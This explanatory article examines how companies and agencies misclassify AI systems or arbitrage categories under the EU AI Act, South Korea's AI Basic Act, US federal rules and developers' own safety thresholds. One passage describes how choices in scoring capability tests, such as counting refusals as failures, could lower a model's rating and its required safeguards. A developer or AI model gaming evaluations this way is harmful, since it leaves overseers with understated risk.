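# Misclassification and category arbitrage under AI rules that depend on a system's category

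## How rules that depend on a category work, and why the category matters

A class-based rule sets duties according to the category of a product, system or company. US fuel-economy law, for example, lets a light truck burn more fuel per mile than a passenger car. Much AI regulation now works the same way. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that attaches many duties to software that sorts job applications and almost none to spam filters.

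A boundary is the test or number that separates one category from the next. Misclassification means placing a system, by mistake or on purpose, in the wrong category under a correct reading of the rule. Category arbitrage means designing, describing or releasing a product so that it falls into a category with lighter requirements while its risk stays about the same.

Categories save officials from having to weigh the risk of every AI product. Weighing each one would be slow, and nobody has settled how to do it. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm includes harm to fundamental rights, such as the right to a fair trial. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the European Commission, which proposed the law, has never presented a method for calculating this risk. Instead,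 the legislators made one rough assessment in the abstract and listed the uses that worried them, so a company or an inspector mostly has to check a product against a list. In tax law too, sorting goods by observable traits lets the system handle a changing range of goods, according to *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2015).

Categories also keep duties away from products that don't need them. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, in its *AI Act* test for small firms, repeats a Commission finding that most small and medium-sized firms would have no obligations under the Act and would gain legal certainty. But a category is only a proxy for risk, so anyone who can change a product's category without changing its risk has a reason to do so.

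### The categories of the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It puts general-purpose models in two separate tiers. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, so they have no single use to judge.

| Category | What belongs there | What follows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Nine practices, including social scoring and "nudification" apps | A ban | February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the ninth (nudification and child abuse material) |
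| High-risk systems under Annex III | Listed uses, such as CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring | Duties on risk management, data, records, human oversight and accuracy | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | Largely the same duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes, AI-generated content | Telling people that they face AI; marking the content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on sale |
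| Minimal risk | Everything else | Voluntary codes | No date |
| General-purpose models | Models able to do many tasks | Documentation, a copyright policy | Already in force |
| Systemic-risk models | The most capable general-purpose models, presumptively those above 10^25 FLOP | Also notice to the Commission and cybersecurity duties | Already in force |

FLOP here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the party that develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties. A provider may exempt an Annex III system that it judges to pose no significant risk.

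The four-level picture is a simplification. Gasiola and colleagues leave out the transparency level, usually called "limited risk", because legal scholars have argued that it is not a distinct level. For example, a chatbot that screens job applicants can be subject to both the transparency duties and the high-risk ones.

The Annex III duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system that reaches the market before December 2027 comes under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, notes that the new dates will hold even if the technical standards are not ready. Companies are therefore classifying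 systems now for duties that begin in a year or more, with no enforcement record yet to learn from.

### What it costs to land on the heavier side

Two hypothetical firms each have 100 employees and sell software to employers. The first firm's product checks that job applications are complete and books interviews. The second firm's product does the same and also sorts CVs by how well they match the job. The two programs may share nearly all their code, but CV sorting is on the high-risk list. Administrative recruitment tools that do not limit access to jobs may fall outside it, according to Paul, Weiss's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. So only the second firm clearly needs a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products), technical documentation and a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements before sale).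 Critics of the Act most often quote a cost of €400,000 for all this.

That number has a messy history. It became famous in 2021 through Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a pro-industry think tank. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost of one high-risk product at up to €400,000 for a small business, about 40% of its profits. Mueller was drawing on research done for the Commission. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, had estimated €193,000 to €330,050 for setting up a quality management system and getting one product through assessment, plus €71,400 a year to stay compliant. Together that makes €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year. They attribute this range to a single expert, who had in mind a company of 100 people with no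 quality management system. For smaller firms they scaled it with a simple formula:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100)

A firm with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000, or roughly €159,000 to €202,000 if it already has a system to upgrade. A smaller firm would not pay much less, because the fixed cost alone is €167,000 to €236,000 for a firm that starts from nothing.

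CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected to Mueller's use of it. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) stressed that a company pays the full sum only if it does not already have a quality management system. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that €400,000 would be a "truly exceptional case", taken from the medical devices sector. Mueller replied that if established firms already have such systems, the rules protect them against newcomers.

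The €400,000 figure is a real estimate, but it is the top of one expert's range, for a firm at least twice the size of the one Mueller described. Costs could still exceed it, because Renda and colleagues left out outside legal advice and the cost of waiting for certification. However, they worked from a draft of the law and included outside audits, which many Annex III providers will not need under the final text.

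The dispute continues. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the industry lobby DIGITALEUROPE, puts the initial costs for a firm with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000. Bonefeld-Dahl cites the 2021 study for the lower figure, but roughly that amount is the top of the study's range for a firm of this size.

Estimates for the whole economy differ even more. Mueller estimated €31 billion over five years, but CEPS replied that he had applied a 17% compliance cost to all AI investment, even though the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller himself says that the debate depends on what fraction of systems falls into that category.

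For general-purpose models, the burden looks much lighter relative to investment. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated compliance costs at 0.07% to 1.34% of total investment per model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, under the strictest draft then under discussion. The Future Society was arguing for tougher rules and Mueller was arguing against the Act, so both sets of numbers deserve some suspicion.

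### Notches and regulatory arbitrage

The incentive depends on there being a jump, not on the exact figure. Economists call such a jump a notch, and *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) examines notches in tax systems. The tax scholar Shaviro (2010) explains the idea with an imaginary 10% tax on the entire income of anyone earning $100,000 or more. Someone whose income rises by one cent, from $99,999.99 to $100,000, then owes $10,000 in tax.

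The same arithmetic applies to a product near a boundary. A company just over the line gains by moving back whenever the move costs less than the heavier category would add, whether or not the move reduces risk. If the CV-sorting firm can either drop the sorting function and lose €150,000 in sales, or keep it and rewrite its brochures and contracts for €20,000, the rewrite is cheaper, provided that it changes the product's category. If duties rose gradually with risk, a trivial change would save little.

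K varies between companies. By Renda and colleagues' figures, most of the one-off cost is for systems that serve the whole company, and the items tied to a particular product come to only €13,000 to €37,500. A company that already sells one high-risk product therefore has less reason to contest the classification of a second, and the incentive to avoid the high-risk category is strongest for firms that have no such products.

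Another drawback of the category boundary is that some firms avoid building regulated systems, even though this involves no gaming of the rules. Interviewees told Renda and colleagues that they might not build regulated AI systems at all. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer that had developed an AI camera to stop animals from triggering its safety barriers at night, but abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements.

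Lawyers have studied this kind of gaming as regulatory arbitrage. *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Fleischer, 2010) defines it as exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its legal treatment. The parties restructure the deal to cut regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics". Category arbitrage is close to this, but the gap is between a system's risk and its legal treatment. Gasiola and colleagues call a version of it "risk hacking", and expect it if providers and deployers control how risk is measured.

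Pollman (2019), in *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage*, asks why arbitrage is not more common when the gains can be so large. The paper starts from five constraints that Fleischer identified: legal constraints (a court or an agency may refuse to accept the new label), the transaction costs of restructuring, the professional standards of advisers, ethics, and politics. In the terms used above, these constraints raise the cost of moving but don't reduce K.

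### Error, redesign, avoision and evasion

Suppose the CV-sorting firm treats its product as ordinary software. If its managers never understood that Annex III covers CV sorting, they have made an honest error. If they remove the sorting function and sell only the interview calendar, they have lawfully redesigned the product and lowered its risk, which is a result the rule is meant to encourage. If they keep the sorting and have a recruiter click "approve" on every ranking without reading it, hoping that this changes the product's category, they are attempting avoision. Avoision is conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. If they tell the authority that the sorting is switched off when it is running, they are committing evasion. In all four cases, an inspector may at first see the same thing, a product on sale that the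 company does not treat as high-risk.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) is the fullest attempt to map avoision under the AI Act. It lists only strategies that comply with the letter of the Act, go against its intent and make economic sense for the firm, and it sorts them into three levels.

At the level of scope, a firm tries to stay outside the Act altogether. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers avoided the rules in a similar way, by using radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified. At the level of exemptions, the firm accepts that the Act covers its field but claims an exemption, such as the one for scientific research. Japan similarly killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from whaling rules. At the level of categories, the firm accepts regulation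 but aims for a more lightly regulated category, for instance by presenting an educational product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

These strategies are mostly hypotheses. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documented avoision of the Act when they wrote, that no court had interpreted it, and that some of their strategies might prove implausible. The analogies show that firms try such strategies, but not that they succeed. One example, the research defence in US patent law, failed for several defendants who tried it. Another, Volkswagen's software for cutting emissions during tests, was plainly illegal, so it fits poorly with a definition that excludes unlawful conduct.

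Their example for the level of categories is the 2001 Chrysler PT Cruiser. Most buyers saw it as a small car, but CBS News reported that Chrysler sold it as a truck with the government's approval, at a time when a company's cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks only 20.7. WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* explains that it qualified as a truck because of its minivan-like seating and flat load floor. It used less fuel than a typical truck, so classifying it as one raised the average fuel economy of Chrysler's truck fleet and left room for less efficient models, without saving any fuel.

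According to Yew and colleagues, Chrysler also imported the vehicles as passenger cars, to avoid a tax on imported light trucks, and then tore out the rear seats so that they counted as light trucks under the environmental rules. The same vehicle would then have been a car under one law and a truck under another. This account rests on their paper alone and fits poorly with the explanation in WardsAuto, where the vehicle was a truck *because of* its seating, so it is safer as an illustration than as history. The fuel-economy part is well supported, and the truck classification ended when US regulators redrew the boundary so that the PT Cruiser would no longer qualify.

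## Who assigns the category

Under the AI Act, a company that makes software for sorting CVs reads the list of high-risk uses, decides for itself whether its product is high-risk, and acts on that conclusion. This is self-classification, in which the company whose duties depend on the category also assigns it. In designation, a public authority decides the category. The two methods differ in who knows the facts, who benefits from a lighter category and how much work the authority has to do, and many rules combine them.

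| Who assigns | Example | Who holds the facts | Who gains from a lighter category | Work for the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | High-risk systems in the EU | The provider | The provider | Little before sale; afterwards it must find the errors |
| The provider, with an optional government ruling | High-impact AI in South Korea | The provider, which writes the request | The provider | One review per request |
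| A public authority | Systemic-risk models in the EU | Mostly the provider, which must report them | The provider | A decision, and sometimes a court case |
| The user | High-impact AI in US federal agencies | The agency and its suppliers | The agency | Little, unless the White House asks for the file |
| The developer, under its own policy | Anthropic's risk thresholds | The developer | The developer | None, because no authority takes part |

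### The provider decides

A provider knows what its software does, what data went into it and what the sales staff have promised. The national authority may know none of this when the product goes on sale. Self-classification leaves the decision to the best-informed party and requires almost nothing of the authority at that stage. Under advance approval, the authority would have to open a file on every AI product in a listed field, and on many others whose makers only wanted to be sure of their category.

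The drawback of self-classification is the conflict of interest, because the firm that would pay for the heavier category also judges whether it applies. A firm that wrongly treats its product as high-risk pays for the mistake immediately, while one that wrongly treats it as ordinary software pays only if somebody notices. The authority can review the classification later, but it has to find the product first.

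A small provider may understand its own code fully and still misread Annex III of the EU AI Act. South Korea gives such companies somebody to ask about how the law classifies their product.

### Asking the government to confirm

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its more heavily regulated category is "high-impact AI". *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defines this as AI that operates in a listed area and can significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. The listed areas include drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, hiring, loan assessments and the grading of schoolchildren.

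A system has to meet both halves of the definition. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm's summary of the government guidelines, the company first checks whether its system operates in a listed area, then weighs how essential the affected rights are and how far the AI raises the risk to them. The second step leaves much more room for disagreement than the first, which is fairly mechanical.

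The company must do this review before it offers the product. It may then ask the Minister of Science and ICT to identify the category, according to another law firm's summary, Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, reports that the ministry opened an online form for these requests. In its notice, the ministry tells companies to review their own system first and to ask only if they still need confirmation. The company attaches a description of the product and an outline of its training data. A free help desk gives advice but doesn't rule on the category.

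The procedure can involve an expert committee, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The draft decree gave the government 30 days to reply, as Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* reported, and the ministry can extend this once by another 30 days. A company planning a launch therefore has to allow up to two months for a reply.

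Under this option, the ministry reviews each request instead of every product, and the applicant supplies the facts. A company that is unsure of its category can get an official answer, but one that expects the answer to be "high-impact" has a reason not to apply and to keep its own, lighter reading. The option should therefore catch honest mistakes better than category arbitrage, though the law is too new for anyone to have shown this.

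The duties already apply, but reluctant companies face little pressure so far. According to Shin & Kim, breaching the review duty can lead to a corrective order, and failing to tell users in advance about high-impact AI can bring a fine of up to 30 million won. But the government has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

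Some companies may conclude that they have no need to ask how their AI is classified. At a November seminar covered in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a lender that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The lender provides its customers with loans, not AI, so it could argue that it is neither an AI developer nor an AI deployer under the Act. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them, which would make the result hard to challenge. Kang said the text should rule out such a reading, but did not say that the law exempts this lender.

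### The Commission designates

Under the AI Act, the European Commission decides the category of a general-purpose model, but the company starts the procedure. The Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the steps as they have stood since the July 2026 amendments.

Suppose a developer works out on 1 March that a model in training will pass 10^25 FLOP in May, which triggers the presumption of systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and by 15 March at the latest. The two weeks start when it becomes known that the model will meet the condition, so the developer can't wait until training ends. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.

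The developer may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception because specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risks. The developer has to prove this. If it can't, and its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them and the model counts as a systemic-risk model. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

Not reporting a model is riskier in the EU than in South Korea. If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has reported, it may designate the model. It may also designate models on its own initiative, or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria in Annex XIII that it can update.

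A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. By its wording, this route covers only models designated under the Annex XIII criteria. The article provides no equivalent for a developer that notified its model and argued unsuccessfully for an exception.

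The Commission still depends on companies for the main fact, how much compute went into a model, because outsiders can't observe it. Notification solves this problem only if developers count honestly. Designation is also practical only because few models are this large. Officials can write a reasoned decision on each of them, but they could hardly do so for every recruitment tool sold in Europe.

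Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list would let customers and rivals notice a missing model. In May 2026, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page gave providers an e-mail address for notifications and said the 10^25 threshold was under review. It named no models, but the Commission may have published the list elsewhere.

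### How Zalando disputed the count

Companies have already fought designations under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated the fashion retailer Zalando in April 2023, after counting more than 83 million users. Zalando challenged the designation in court, claiming it had about 30 million users.

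Both numbers described Zalando's website, where the company sells its own stock and hosts other sellers through its Partner Programme. The EU's General Court agreed with Zalando that only the hosted part counts as an online platform, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025). The relevant number was therefore how many people had seen information from outside sellers.

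Zalando couldn't say how many of its 83 million visitors had been exposed to outside sellers' listings. For some products sold both by Zalando and by others, the site showed a single page with identical text and images, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando estimated 30 million from the value of Partner Programme sales, but sales are a poor measure of exposure, since a visitor can look at an outside seller's shoes and then buy Zalando's own, or buy nothing. Because Zalando could not separate the visitors who had been exposed from those who had not, the court let the Commission count all 83 million.

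Zalando lost the case because it lacked records, even though the court accepted its argument about which users count. If courts take the same approach to Article 52, a developer that wants to rebut the presumption will need data that distinguish its model from others, and a plausible estimate may not be enough.

Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that the lack of a common counting method led to an "incoherent, uneven application of the law". That is a fair criticism of a numerical threshold, even though the court rejected the company's arguments about legal certainty and equal treatment. The case also shows how long an authority may have to defend a designation, since the judgment came in September 2025, more than two years after the decision it upheld.

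### US agencies classify their own uses

In the US federal government, the agency that uses the AI assigns the category. The rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Like the Korean law, the memorandum calls the category with stricter rules "high-impact", but it defines the term differently. The AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and give affected people a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI.

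A lighter category saves an agency staff time and can keep a useful tool running, even though the agency makes no profit from it. To guard against this temptation, the memo lists certain kinds of use that are presumed to be high-impact, and an official who disagrees must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. That officer can reverse the determination at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow. However, both officials work for the same agency, and OMB sees the file only if it asks.

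The label also affects what the public can see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies cover some uses of off-the-shelf commercial products with a general certification, but requires them to report every high-impact use individually.

The consolidated inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 445 of these, or 12.3%, are high-impact. The year before, agencies flagged 351 uses, or 16.5%, under a Biden-era test that covered AI able to "control or significantly influence" outcomes.

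The narrower test only partly explains the drop in the share of uses that are high-impact. NASA's inventory also grew from 18 uses to 425, mainly because the agency began reporting research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Only one of NASA's uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%, still lower than the year before.

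To better isolate the effect of the new test, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept the heavier label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Eight other uses gained the label. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

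Agencies also determined that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, about one for every four they accepted as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the "principal basis" definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era policy, said the definition could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

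Agencies made some of the changes close to the April deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and that the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The earlier Copilot labels may have been wrong, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, though the timing of the changes looks suspicious.

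The Department of Homeland Security's July inventory update includes a change that is harder to defend. The department's border agency had listed a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the agency moved the tool to "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no justification and deleted the risk management details it had already entered. Without that information, people outside the department can't tell whether the downgrade is correct.

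The department did explain why it downgraded another tool, a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud. It called the tool an advanced search function whose outputs were not a principal basis for any decision. It also moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact, so not every revision reduced the department's duties.

An agency can also avoid the requirements without changing a system's category. Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, among other conditions. The immigration enforcement agency ICE moved its licence-plate tool back to pilot status in the July update, although the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) took four high-impact uses out of deployment around the April deadline, which also exempted them. If the VA really stopped using them, this is a result the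 memo was meant to produce.

Classifying a use as high-impact doesn't guarantee that the safeguards are in place. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required risk-management information.

### Developers rate their own models

Large AI developers also sort their models into categories set by their own safety policies rather than by law. These policies define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a model that crosses one is supposed to get stronger safeguards. The developer writes the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and pays for the safeguards.

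Anthropic made two such decisions in November 2026, with opposite outcomes. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This threshold applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected, and Anthropic based its decision on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done.

Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The timing doesn't prove that METR's work caused the heavier rating. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because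 Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers novel weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers weapons that are not novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

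A rating can also depend on small choices in how a test is scored. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI. When its model GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI cautiously counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. A developer that counted refusals as failures would get a lower score from the same answers, and perhaps a category with lighter rules.

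OpenAI partly disclosed this choice, but it isn't required to present it as a value judgement. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers make such judgements. Developers would still make the decisions, but they would have to record their decision at each point on the list. The office has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations since August 2026, and with comparable records it could see which developers' choices consistently differed from the others'.

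## Whether a system falls under the rules at all

A CV sorter can be high-risk under the AI Act only if it is an "AI system", has some connection to the EU, and is not exempt. A company that successfully argues that its system fails one of these conditions can escape the whole Act, rather than just move to a lighter category. These conditions correspond to the scope and exemption levels in the taxonomy by Yew and colleagues.

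### The definition of an AI system

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers, from its input, how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a model that stops learning when its training ends still qualifies. Most software runs on a machine and influences something, so inference is the main criterion that separates AI from other programs.

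Recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, says a system can infer by learning from data how to reach an objective or by reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded. It excludes systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". The Act therefore doesn't cover a payroll program that deducts 20% above a set income, but it does cover a program that learned from 10,000 past hiring decisions which CVs to rank first. It can also cover an old medical expert system, even though people encoded all its knowledge, and it isn't obvious how such a system differs from a very long list of payroll rules.

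The European Commission tried to clarify this in its 2025 guidelines on the definition, which don't bind the courts. The guidelines apply "infers how to generate outputs" both to how a system was built and to what it does when it runs. But they exclude some systems that can infer in a narrow manner, because of their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". Examples include chess programs that use classical heuristics and forecasts that repeat a historical average.

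Neither the Act nor the guidelines define "limited capacity". The phrase fits badly with Article 3(1), where adaptation is optional, so a system's failure to adjust itself can hardly decide whether it is excluded. The guidelines mention logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in a passage on excluded optimisation tools. A bank could cite that passage to argue that a credit-scoring model built with logistic regression is excluded. That argument would be weak, because the passage concerns optimisation, the bank's model learns its weights from data, and credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list.

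Rule-based software wrapped around a learned model is harder to classify. Suppose a learned model scores CVs and saves the scores in a table. A second program, written entirely by hand, later removes applicants without a work permit and sorts the rest by score. The vendor calls the product "rule-based ranking". Yew and colleagues call this tactic "reverse AI-washing" and point out that the wrapper may pass on the risks of the AI underneath.

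The product is probably still an AI system, because its ranking depends on scores that no person defined and Article 3(1) doesn't require every component to infer. The answer is less clear if the vendor uses machine learning once, to find five traits that predict success in the job, and then has an employee write five fixed rules based on those traits and delete the model. The guidelines' point about how a system was built supports calling this AI, but the vendor could cite "limited capacity" in response. Whoever classifies the product needs to know where the rules came from, which may not be clear from the running code.

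AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, are an easier case. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents meet every element of the definition, although the Act never uses "agent" as a legal category. An agent built on another company's general-purpose model has to be classified twice. The model's developer has duties for the model, and the company that built the agent has any duties that apply to the system.

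### Connections to the EU market

Article 2(1) covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Placing on the market means making a system available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. Putting into service means supplying it for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the EU. The Act also covers deployers located in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. For general-purpose models, only placing on the market counts.

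Under the rule on outputs, a company cannot avoid the Act just by running its software outside Europe. The Act applies, for example, if a company in Ohio ranks CVs for an employer in Berlin. Yew and colleagues describe ways around this rule that add a step between the AI and the EU customer. In one, a person outside the EU reads the AI's output and makes the decision that affects people in Europe. In another, several models outside the EU label the speech, images and sounds in a video, a rule-based program merges the labels into one tag, and only that tag reaches European users. The company could then say that Europeans receive the output of a person or of ordinary software.

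Recital 22 applies the Act to output "intended to be used in the Union", with the stated aim of preventing circumvention. The video company's argument looks weak, since the tag is a shorter form of the AI's output. The argument is stronger if a person in Ohio reads the CVs and reaches an independent view, but the company then loses much of the saving that made the software attractive.

Moving servers abroad achieves even less for a deployer based in the EU, because the Act applies to it based on its own location. Yew and colleagues mention a US case in which Google argued that an Illinois biometric privacy law did not cover processing on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. Yew and colleagues think copyright offers more room for avoidance, since it is unsettled whether EU copyright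 law covers model training outside the EU. Under Recital 106 of the Act, providers selling models in the EU should follow EU copyright rules wherever they train the models, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

### The research exemptions

The Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but it doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions. A model built only to study proteins in a university laboratory can fall under the first exemption, and work on a CV sorter can fall under the second until the sorter launches.

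According to Recital 25, the purpose of Article 2(8) is to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Without this provision, a start-up might have to write full technical documentation for a prototype it throws away a week later.

Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, argued while the Act was still a draft that the research exemption could be used for arbitrage. Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023) summarises her starting point, which is that the drafters had failed to consider that modern research often involves many disciplines and a mix of public and private bodies. Yew and colleagues build on Colonna's work, noting that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a company could label product work as research while keeping the results secret. The same team may do both research and product work, and a dataset collected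 under the exemption can end up in a product without anyone planning it.

Defenders of the EU AI Act's research exemption can point out that it covers only systems whose sole purpose is research. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical research, explains that a system used only in a laboratory is exempt. A diagnostic system in routine patient care is not, and neither is a commercial tool that a hospital uses only for research. University staff therefore can't assume that they are exempt, as *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) also warns. The medical article finds it unclear whether the exemption covers a system that began as a practical product and was later redirected to research, because research may have to be the sole purpose from the start.

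The same article warns that an overly rigid reading could hinder legitimate collaboration. This complicates Colonna's argument, because a strict rule would hurt the same mixed public and private projects that a company could abuse.

Much depends on what "scientific" means, and EU law has no common definition. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, looks for one in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH distinguishes product development from scientific research, which it defines as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, while finding ways to use graphics chips more efficiently for the next model would be product development.

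Pistillo also sees the limits of this analogy. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, is science on an enormous scale. The EU's data protection law defines scientific research much more broadly than REACH does, and includes applied and privately funded research. A company would presumably cite the data protection law, and a regulator REACH.

However, neither exemption applies once a system goes on the market, so a product that comes out of exempt research then falls under the Act. The exemptions are therefore most useful to a company for systems it never sells or has not yet sold.

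### The open-source exemptions

The open-source rules for systems and for general-purpose models are easy to confuse.

| | AI systems (Article 2(12)) | General-purpose models (Article 53(2)) |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must release | The system, under a free and open-source licence | The model, under a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, with its weights and information on its architecture and use |
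| What the provider escapes | The whole Act | Technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model |
| What still applies | Nothing | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Who cannot use it | Providers of systems that are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties | Providers of systemic-risk models |

The open-source exemption for systems relieves developers of few duties. An open-source CV sorter can't use it because the product is high-risk, and an open-source spam filter has almost no duties to avoid. The partial exemption for models matters more, because developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk tier can avoid substantial paperwork.

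"Open-washing" means claiming the benefits of openness while holding back what would make a release useful to others. Yew and colleagues give missing documentation, sign-up forms and restrictive licences as examples. They also suggest that a company might release a model that hardly anyone else can afford to run, or leave out the safety tools that others would need to use it in the EU. The Act offers lighter duties in return for a contribution to research and the economy, but in these cases the company would make that contribution in name only.

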